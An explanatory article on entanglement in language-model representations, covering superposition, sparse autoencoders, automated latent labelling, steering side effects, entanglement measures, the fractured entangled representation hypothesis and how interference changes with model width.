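# Entangled representations in larger language models and the limits of interpreting them feature by feature

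## What are features, and how do researchers find them in a language model?

A feature is a property of the text, or of the model's own state, that a language model represents in its internal numbers. "This passage is in French" and "this line of code contains an error" could both be features. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained models work inside, often split a model's internal activity into features, give each one a meaning, and explain the model's behaviour in those terms. This approach assumes that a researcher can read or change one feature without disturbing the rest. Entanglement, in which the representations of different concepts share structure, puts that assumption in doubt.

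### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which first convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Each part computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses the transformer as this running sum, which is called the residual stream.

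An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The number of dimensions in the residual stream is the model's width, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A model's size usually means its parameter count, the total number of learned weights, which can grow through extra layers while the width stays fixed. The feed-forward part contains neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

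The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and all of their output has to reach the later layers through it.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

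h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + ρ₃(x)w₃ + …

where h(x) is the activation for input x, each w is the fixed direction of one feature, and each ρ(x) is a number for how strongly that feature is present. To read a feature, one measures how far the activation extends along its direction.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave two reasons to think that features correspond to directions. One is the well-known result that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The other is that a neuron computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, and would need more steps otherwise. They also showed how hard it is to define a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is a feature, which seems wrong. Counting only properties that humans can understand would exclude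 anything a model has discovered that people have not. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. The toy-model experiments showed this in a small artificial network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

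Storing features along overlapping directions causes interference, an error in reading one feature caused by other active features. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with directions of length one, a feature with value 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and about −0.81 along each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small offset removes the weak positive ones. This works as long as few features are active together, which is why sparsity matters so much to the theory.

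Superposition would also explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. If the pentagon's two dimensions were neurons, each would respond to at least four of the five features. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they are common in real models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

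Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, each on its own neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features remain at right angles. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in a way that ruled out superposition and still found polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that represents two features can reduce prediction error more than a neuron that represents one.

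### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If features outnumber an activation's dimensions, a useful decomposition needs more directions than the activation has dimensions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. The main example here is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

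The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a value for each unit:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ a learned offset. These units are the latents, and for any given token nearly all of them are zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction dᵢ in activation space and adds the directions up in proportion to the latents' values, together with a constant c:

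x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the latents, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. With the first term alone, the SAE could rebuild every activation from a blend of thousands of latents, none of which would have to mean anything. The second term multiplies each latent's value by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could avoid almost all of the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

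This loss does not measure whether the latents are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues say it is a proxy for interpretability, and that they lack a ground truth to check it against. Researchers also choose the number of latents, or dictionary size, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

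Many papers, including this one, call the units of an SAE "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because the method has to establish whether a latent corresponds to one of the model's features.

A probe is the supervised alternative. To build one for French, a researcher collects activations from French and non-French text and fits a simple, usually linear classifier to tell them apart. A version that takes less compute subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Either way, the researcher must name the concept beforehand and supply examples. An SAE needs neither, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it leaves the researcher with millions of unnamed latents.

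Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on seven concepts. For each concept, they built a difference vector from the same one or two examples they had used to find a matching latent, then tried steering Claude 3 Sonnet with each. The vectors worked about as well as the latents for two concepts, and only the latents worked for the other five. This comparison used very little data, and the researchers note that probes built from more data may do as well as latents or better. Probes are also limited as evidence, because a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input readable in this way.

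### Labelling latents and testing the labels

Researchers use other language models to name latents because there are millions of them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method for neurons. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active, and it wrote a short explanation of that activity. GPT-4 then used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activity on further text. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

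Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted this to SAE latents for about 200 dollars per million labels. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and recorded where each latent fired. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then read 40 short passages for each latent, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a label. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be clear but too narrow, while those based on the full range of activation strengths can become too vague to be useful.

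Paulo and colleagues score a label by treating it as a classifier. In their "detection" test, a model reads the label and a mix of passages, and judges which passages activate the latent. In their "fuzzing" test, it reads passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the right tokens. A label that names the right word but misses the context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Both tests include text on which the latent is inactive, which matters because a typical latent is inactive on almost all text.

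Labels need testing because one that sounds right can still predict activity poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports an audit of GPT-4's explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Among the top 0.6%, which GPT-4 itself had rated as well explained, a neuron fired about two-thirds of the time when its explanation implied it would (a precision of 0.64). The audit covered neurons, not SAE latents, which tend to be easier to describe.

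These tests all compare a label with text, but two others intervene on the model. In ablation, a researcher sets a latent to zero at some token, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the prediction changes. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared the continuations "sad" and "happy". The two latents whose removal had the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which suggests that the model had already inferred part of John's mood by its middle layer.

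To steer a model, the researcher fixes a latent at a high or negative value, adds back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, and lets the model continue. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, useful values usually lay between −10 and 10 times the latent's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model kept repeating the same token.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

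The Golden Gate Bridge latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is an example of a successful interpretation. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well this label fitted the text for about 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations all fitted closely. Weak activations fitted less closely and included references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes, including a slightly wrong label, an imperfect SAE and interference between overlapping directions, but do not determine which ones apply.

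It is harder to measure whether the latent fires *whenever* the bridge comes up, because nobody has an unbiased sample of all text about it. As a basic check, the researchers ran the model on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. In every one, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

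Anthropic's researchers then set the latent to ten times its natural maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would tell of a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. This is good evidence for the latent's label because the label came only from texts on which the latent fired, while the steering took place on prompts where it was inactive. It is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works, because it shows what the later layers do with an extreme input but little about how much they rely on the latent at normal strength.

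### Three claims in one label

To call this "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is to make three claims at once, and they need different evidence.

One is that the latent is active on text about the bridge and inactive elsewhere. Prediction scores and the Wikipedia check provide evidence about whether this is true.

Another is that the model uses the feature to produce its output. Templeton and colleagues warn that a latent could respond consistently to something and have no function. On the two prompts where they made the comparison, how active a latent was poorly predicted how much its ablation mattered, with a correlation of only 0.12. A latent can also affect the output without responding to an easily described kind of text. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, which a label based only on the text that activates it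 would miss.

The third claim is that changing the latent changes the named concept and nothing else. The bridge demonstration hardly tests this, because it shows the intended effect but doesn't measure unintended ones. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured unintended effects for 29 latents in the same model. Turning up a latent for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, even though the latent does not necessarily fire on text about age bias.

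Entanglement can undermine each claim in a different way. When directions overlap, a latent may fire because a neighbouring concept is present, which makes its label wrong for some of the text. A concept may be readable from the activations only because it shares structure with another concept that the model uses. The reading is then accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses the first concept in its reasoning. Pushing the activations along a shared direction changes every concept that lies partly along it, including those the label doesn't mention.

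## What does it mean for features to be entangled, and how is it measured?

Entangled features can share a direction, a neuron, a region of activation space or a piece of computation, and each kind of sharing needs its own kind of measurement. A model may look heavily entangled by one measure and hardly at all by another.

### Five meanings of the word

In the geometric sense, features are entangled when their directions overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies the word to any two directions that are not at right angles. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. In a well-known example from word vectors, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse" because the direction for gender overlaps with directions for professions. When two directions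 overlap, pushing an activation along one also moves it along the other.

Other researchers call features entangled when a single neuron or latent represents several concepts, which makes it polysemantic, so its activity is poor evidence for any one of them. Measures of polysemanticity are usually based on how much the inputs that activate a unit have in common. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) takes pairs of inputs that activate the same latent and compares the sets of concepts that the SAE detects in each. The score is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either. A latent for bird wings should score high, because beaks and feathers tend to accompany wings. A latent for negation might score low despite having a single meaning, because negation appears in every kind of text.

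Entanglement can also describe whole subject domains. A model's activations for biology texts and for other texts form two clouds of points, which may overlap. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) used the word this way for classes of data, where entanglement is low if each point lies closer to points of its own class than to points of other classes. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, divide the spread within two clouds by the distance between them, and Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, apply a score of this type to language models. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) uses entropy to measure how well models separate words and short phrases. Scores based on spread can be high even when a probe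 separates the clouds perfectly. For example, two wide, flat, parallel clouds can lie close together and still have room for a flat surface between them.

In a more practical sense, features are entangled when intervening on one concept also changes others, and entanglement is measured by the size of these side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, takes the root mean square of the changes in behaviours that the researchers did not try to alter, so improvements count as entanglement along with harms. This directly tests what someone editing the model cares about, but it does not identify the cause, which could be overlapping directions or processing in later layers.

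Finally, entanglement can refer to computation. A model may use one mechanism for tasks that ought to be independent, or several mechanisms where one would do. Editing a mechanism could then disturb an unrelated ability or leave a duplicate untouched. Researchers have no standard measure of this kind of entanglement in language models.

| What is entangled | Typical measure | What a high level implies |
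|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | Cosine between two directions | A push along one direction also registers along the other |
| Neurons or latents | How little the inputs that activate a unit have in common | The unit's activity is poor evidence for any single concept |
| Subject domains | Spread within the clouds of activations, relative to the distance between them | Removing knowledge of one domain may damage the other |
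| Effects of interventions | Size of the off-target effects | This intervention cannot control the concepts separately |
| Computation | In small image networks, the share of weights that spoil the picture when altered | An edit may disturb unrelated abilities or miss duplicates |

### Why a feature can read cleanly and steer badly

A small calculation shows how the geometric and practical meanings are related. Suppose a model represents two features along directions u and v, each of length one, with a cosine of 0.3. Suppose also that the later layers ignore any reading along v below 0.5. When the feature along u is active at strength 1, it registers along v as

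1 × (u · v) = 0.3

and the threshold removes it. On ordinary text, the two features look independent.

Suppose a researcher steers the model by adding 4u to the activation. This push alone has a component of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 along v, which is above the threshold, so the later layers respond as if the second feature were present. Any push above about 1.7 would have the same effect. A feature can therefore appear separate from others when it is read and still be entangled with them when it is steered. Large pushes are normal in steering experiments. For example, experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet set latents to as much as ten times their observed maximum.

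The clean reading also depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. If two other features each have a cosine of 0.3 with v and are both active at strength 1, their interference adds up to 0.6 and passes the threshold without any steering.

A researcher who knows about v can avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues point out that the direction used to read a feature need not be the feature's own direction. In this example, the direction u − 0.3v is at right angles to v, so the second feature doesn't affect a reading along it. Steering along this direction also works, since a push of 4 registers as 3.64 along u and zero along v. But when features outnumber dimensions, the other features' directions can span the whole space, and then no direction is at right angles to all of them.

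In language models, the best direction for reading a concept can be weak for steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. Directions at the probing end of the range had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference vector, which is the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. For the same amount of side effect, the researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along these directions as along the difference vector, but this did not make up for their poor alignment with it.

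### Measuring the entanglement of one feature

Cosines describe pairs of features, but a researcher often wants to know how entangled a particular feature is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define this as the feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length one. The absolute value matters because opposite directions are as hard to separate as identical ones. If the direction for "rude" is exactly opposite to the one for "polite", turning up one always turns down the other.

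Three directions spread evenly in a plane each score 0.5. If one direction lies at 0 degrees and the others at 80 and 100 degrees, the first scores 0.17 and the other two score 0.94. A model can therefore represent one feature more cleanly at the expense of others. The measure ignores how many neighbours a feature has, so a feature with one neighbour at 0.5 scores the same as one with hundreds at 0.5. Calculating it also requires knowing the directions of all competing features, which researchers can obtain in a toy model but not in a full language model.

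Li and colleagues used it to test whether features become less entangled when the training data contain more examples of them. They trained tiny transformers, with a width of four, on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, and these 12 sequences were the features. They varied one source's share of the data and trained ten models on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, its features' scores dropped sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8. That is still a lot of overlap, since the mathematical minimum for the highest score among 12 directions in four dimensions is 0.43.

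The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, using toxicity as the rare feature. They trained every version on the same amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Probes for toxicity, fitted to the outputs of individual attention heads, were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the model without 4chan data. The 25% model also had more heads on which the probes were especially accurate.

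The steering results were more striking. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity and scored the models' output from 0 to 100 on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. In the table, lower is better for both this score and the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan data | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
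| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Stronger steering damaged the 4chan-trained model more, so the fairest comparison is at similar loss. Medium steering of that model gave a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 19.8 at 2.88. With more than 10% 4chan data, the benefit shrank, though the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

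These results fit the idea that more data gives toxicity a cleaner direction, but the evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues calculated the cosine measure only in the toy model. In Olmo-1B, a stronger toxicity signal could raise probe accuracy even if its direction overlapped with others as much as before. Direct preference optimisation, which retrains a model on preferred and rejected answers and uses no steering direction, also worked better on the 10% model (a toxicity of 27.5 against 38.9), so part of the benefit may come from better knowledge of toxicity in general. Li and colleagues varied the data and held model size fixed, so their experiments provide no evidence about scale. But the results suggest that comparing large and small models could mislead if the models also saw different data.

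### How entanglement differs from superposition and polysemanticity

Superposition always produces some entanglement in the geometric sense because it relies on overlapping directions. But this entanglement can also occur without superposition. For example, two features could have a cosine similarity of 0.3 even in a model with a thousand dimensions and only ten features.

Superposition also implies that the features remain recoverable. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder that can read every feature to a chosen accuracy. In their smallest example, two features share one dimension, where the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Their directions are opposite, so each feature has the highest possible score on Li and colleagues' measure. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second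 makes mistakes only when both are active and cancel out. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, this decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains only half, so a linear probe would miss much of the information. No push along the single dimension could raise one feature without lowering the other.

Polysemanticity, in contrast, depends on the units that a researcher chooses to inspect. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, feature a lies along (0.71, 0.71) and feature b along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons are polysemantic, yet the directions are still at right angles:

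0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × (−0.71) = 0

Steering along direction a by any amount leaves the reading of b unchanged, but raising the first neuron alone changes both features equally. The features are therefore entangled only for someone who edits individual neurons rather than directions. As a result, a count of polysemantic neurons can overstate how much the features themselves overlap.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that features usually responded to only one concept, but steering one feature often affected many concepts. Geometric overlap does not reliably predict these effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports pairs of behaviours with high overlap and weak effects on each other, and pairs with low overlap and strong effects. Intervening on one behaviour could also change a second a great deal when the reverse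 intervention did little. In Gemma 2 9B, interventions on deceptive or malicious behaviour spread widely, while interventions on sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content stayed more local. Cosine similarity cannot explain this asymmetry, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. The later layers, which determine how the model uses each direction, must account for some of it.

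### When the overlap reflects a real relation

Some concepts overlap because they are related in the world. Toxic text usually expresses negative sentiment, so a model that kept the two completely separate would miss a real relationship between them.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains why training would favour this kind of overlap. If two features tend to occur together, interference from one can be useful evidence about the other. In the example with u and v, suppose that v's feature is present in 30% of the cases where u's is. If we know only that u's feature is active, a reading of 0.3 along v is then a sensible estimate rather than an error. The paper reports such helpful interference among Christmas-related words in networks that compress text data. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a similar kind of interference, which it calls "structural" and distinguishes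 from "incidental" interference. In its example, features from a hand game share one subspace and features from a coin game share another at right angles to it, so the overlap follows the relations between the features.

A model can be hard to control even when its entangled features reflect a real correlation. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), steering models along one of two axes of cultural values also moved them along the other. The two axes have a correlation of 0.47 across countries in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The models may have learned this correlation, but a user who wants to change them along only one axis still changes them along both.

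In other cases the overlap is a mistake. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some language models mix up the moral, grammatical and economic senses of "good". Removing the direction for moral value made the models' ratings of economic value more accurate, with their correlation with the true values rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. If the overlap had carried useful information about prices, removing it should have made the ratings worse. A high cosine alone could not have shown whether the overlap was useful or a mistake.

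### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

These examples concern how a model represents concepts, whereas Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, ask whether its computation is well organised. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network splits a single concept into disconnected pieces, such as separate procedures for adding numbers in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues compare this to software full of copied and pasted code. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism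 for each concept and keeps unrelated mechanisms separate.

The evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole picture, and plotting a hidden neuron's activity over the same pixels shows what that neuron computes. This makes the network's entire behaviour visible, which is impossible with a language model.

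The best-organised networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew the chosen pictures to produce the next set. Repeated selection eventually produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then gave a network of the same form random weights and trained it to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error in small steps. The two networks' pictures were practically identical.

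The networks differed greatly inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed a patchwork of irregular patterns and no symmetry until its output layer. The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could widen the mouth or close an eye while leaving a recognisable skull, whereas in the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture.

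Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network was just as orderly as the evolved one along directions other than its neurons, like the rotated features described above. They looked at the directions along which the activations varied most, and they changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on treating neurons as the natural units. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still produced meaningful variations.

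Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the weight test into a score. They altered each nonzero weight in turn, asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the right object, and calculated the share of weights that passed. The Picbreeder networks scored 0.63 for the skull, 0.86 for a butterfly and 0.57 for an apple. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero. When Do and colleagues instead removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, the best scores for the three pictures ranged from 0.18 to 0.28. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell in shallower and deeper networks. This suggests that gradient descent can find part of the structure if the architecture is right, and that extra layers can make the structure worse. The experiments tested small image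 networks, not transformers.

Training methods may also help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. Image networks trained this way developed more regular patterns. A two-layer transformer trained on division in modular arithmetic learned to solve unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as it did with only a standard penalty on large weights. The faster learning suggests that regular representations are useful, but it does not show whether the original transformer was fractured. Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work.

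The extension to language models is a conjecture, which Kumar and colleagues support with an analogy and examples of uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. Separate mechanisms for the two cases would explain these failures, but so would a shared mechanism that receives worse input in one of them. GPT-4 passes the animal test, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have unified its procedures or simply learned to cover more cases. Their skull experiment shows that a network can produce correct output while its internal representations are disordered, so deciding between these explanations requires evidence from inside the model.

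They also suggest that fractured and entangled circuitry likely causes superposition and polysemantic neurons. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues point to a simpler cause, at least for superposition. In those models, overlapping directions were an efficient way to store many rare features in few dimensions, without any duplicated mechanism.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, provide more direct evidence of duplication. They gave language models several copies of the same vocabulary, each with different token numbers, so that ordinary English looked like several unrelated languages. A model could have learned the common structure once, but with eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss. More copies also meant a worse final loss at all six model sizes, from 1.1 million to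 about a billion parameters. Starting the copies of each word with identical vectors removed the penalty. The models were therefore able to share what they learned across copies, but ordinary training did not lead them to do so.

Teaching the models to translate between the copies did not reliably help. They learned to translate almost perfectly, but the penalty persisted in most settings, which suggests that a model can connect two representations of a concept without merging them.

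For natural data, Howe and Wingate compare ordinary joint training with two reference models. One is trained on a single form of the data, and the other gives each form its own vocabulary. Multilingual training fell between the two, which suggests partial sharing. Training on biographies together with questions and answers about them did worse than the separate-vocabulary model, so the two formats interfered with each other. This is close to the combination of duplication and interference that Kumar and colleagues describe, although the evidence comes from prediction loss rather than an inspection of the mechanisms. The copied vocabularies are a deliberate worst case, since they remove the shared names and spellings that could help a model connect real languages.

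## What should happen to entanglement as a model gets wider?

Widening a model adds dimensions, so its feature directions can overlap less. But a wider model may also represent more features and have more of them active at once, which adds interference. Researchers can compare the two effects in toy models, where they know every feature. These models cover entanglement in the geometric sense and the reading errors it causes.

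### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Most of the theory builds on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It starts with a list f of n feature values, most of them zero. A matrix W turns the list into an activation h with m dimensions, where the width m is smaller than n:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction of one feature. A decoder then tries to recover f from h. If every direction has length one and the decoder reads feature i along wᵢ, the result is

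wᵢ · h = fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ over all other features j

The sum is the interference, and features with a value of zero add nothing to it. Training balances the error from leaving a feature out, which occurs whenever that feature is active, against the interference with other features that including it causes.

The smallest example is the earlier one of two opposite features in one dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, because both contribute equally to the variation in h. A ReLU decoder does better as they become rarer. For features that each independently have the value 1 with probability p, and are otherwise 0, Shi and colleagues calculate that it explains this share of each feature's variance:

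1 − p / (1 − p)

This comes to 57% when p is 0.3 and 89% when p is 0.1, and it approaches 100% as p approaches zero.

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to f₁ and always read f₂ as zero. The expected squared error is then p, because the decoder is wrong about f₂ whenever it is active. Sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of 2p², because the decoder gets both features wrong when both are active, which happens with probability p². Rare features can therefore share a dimension with little error. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.1 without sharing and 0.02 with it, and at p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

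When features do collide, the information may be permanently lost. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. A ReLU decoder recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when none are active, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

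In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model at a range of widths with 10,000 features, about 50 active at a time. All the features were equally common and equally important, yet narrow networks gave directions to only some and barely represented the rest. Wider networks represented more of them, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. Beyond that width, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m.

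Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of features per dimension peaked near the critical width and then fell. So widening a network can increase superposition while there are still features to add, and reduce it afterwards.

### How far apart can a million directions be?

However a network arranges its features, some overlap is unavoidable once they outnumber the dimensions. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two (the absolute value of their cosine) is at least

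√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which dates from 1974. It can be derived from a table with n rows and n columns that holds the cosines between all pairs of directions. Each diagonal entry is 1, because it is the cosine of a direction with itself. As the directions lie in only m dimensions, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least n²/m. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of that average.

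For a million features, the bound is about 0.036 at a width of 768 (the smallest GPT-2 model) and about 0.011 at a width of 8,192 (Llama 3.1 70B). Increasing the number of features to ten million raises both figures by less than half a percent, because the bound approaches 1/√m as n grows. A wider model could therefore represent many more features than a narrow one and still keep their directions further apart.

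Reaching the bound requires every pair to overlap equally, which is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. This limit is about 295,000 at width 768 and 34 million at width 8,192. With a million features, some pairs in the narrower model must therefore overlap by more than 0.036. Directions chosen at random have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√m, so their typical overlap is close to the bound, although some pairs overlap much more.

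### How noisy is a reading?

Small overlaps can still add up to a large error. Suppose a decoder reads one feature while k others are active, each with strength 1. If the directions are random, each of the others adds an error with a typical size of 1/√m. The errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and their total grows with √k rather than k:

typical noise ≈ √(k/m)

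A realistic value of k is hard to establish. In the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma models, an average of 30 to 73 latents were active on each token, depending on the layer. That makes 50 a reasonable example, but these averages partly reflect how strongly the SAEs' training favoured sparsity. The much larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 active latents.

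| Other active features | Noise at width 768 | Noise at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 533 | 0.83 | 0.26 |

With 50 active features, the wider model's readings are more than three times as clean. The advantage disappears if the wider model has about 533 active features, because the number of active features has then grown by the same factor as the width.

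Noise of 0.26 produces far more false alarms than noise of 0.08. Suppose the decoder counts a feature as active when its reading is above 0.5, and the noise follows a normal distribution. With noise of 0.26, about 2.5% of inactive features would pass the threshold by chance. For a million features, that is about 25,000 false alarms alongside 50 real detections. With noise of 0.08, the expected number of false alarms is far below one. Guo and colleagues also assume normally distributed noise, and they note that this assumption overstates how much noise gets through the ReLU.

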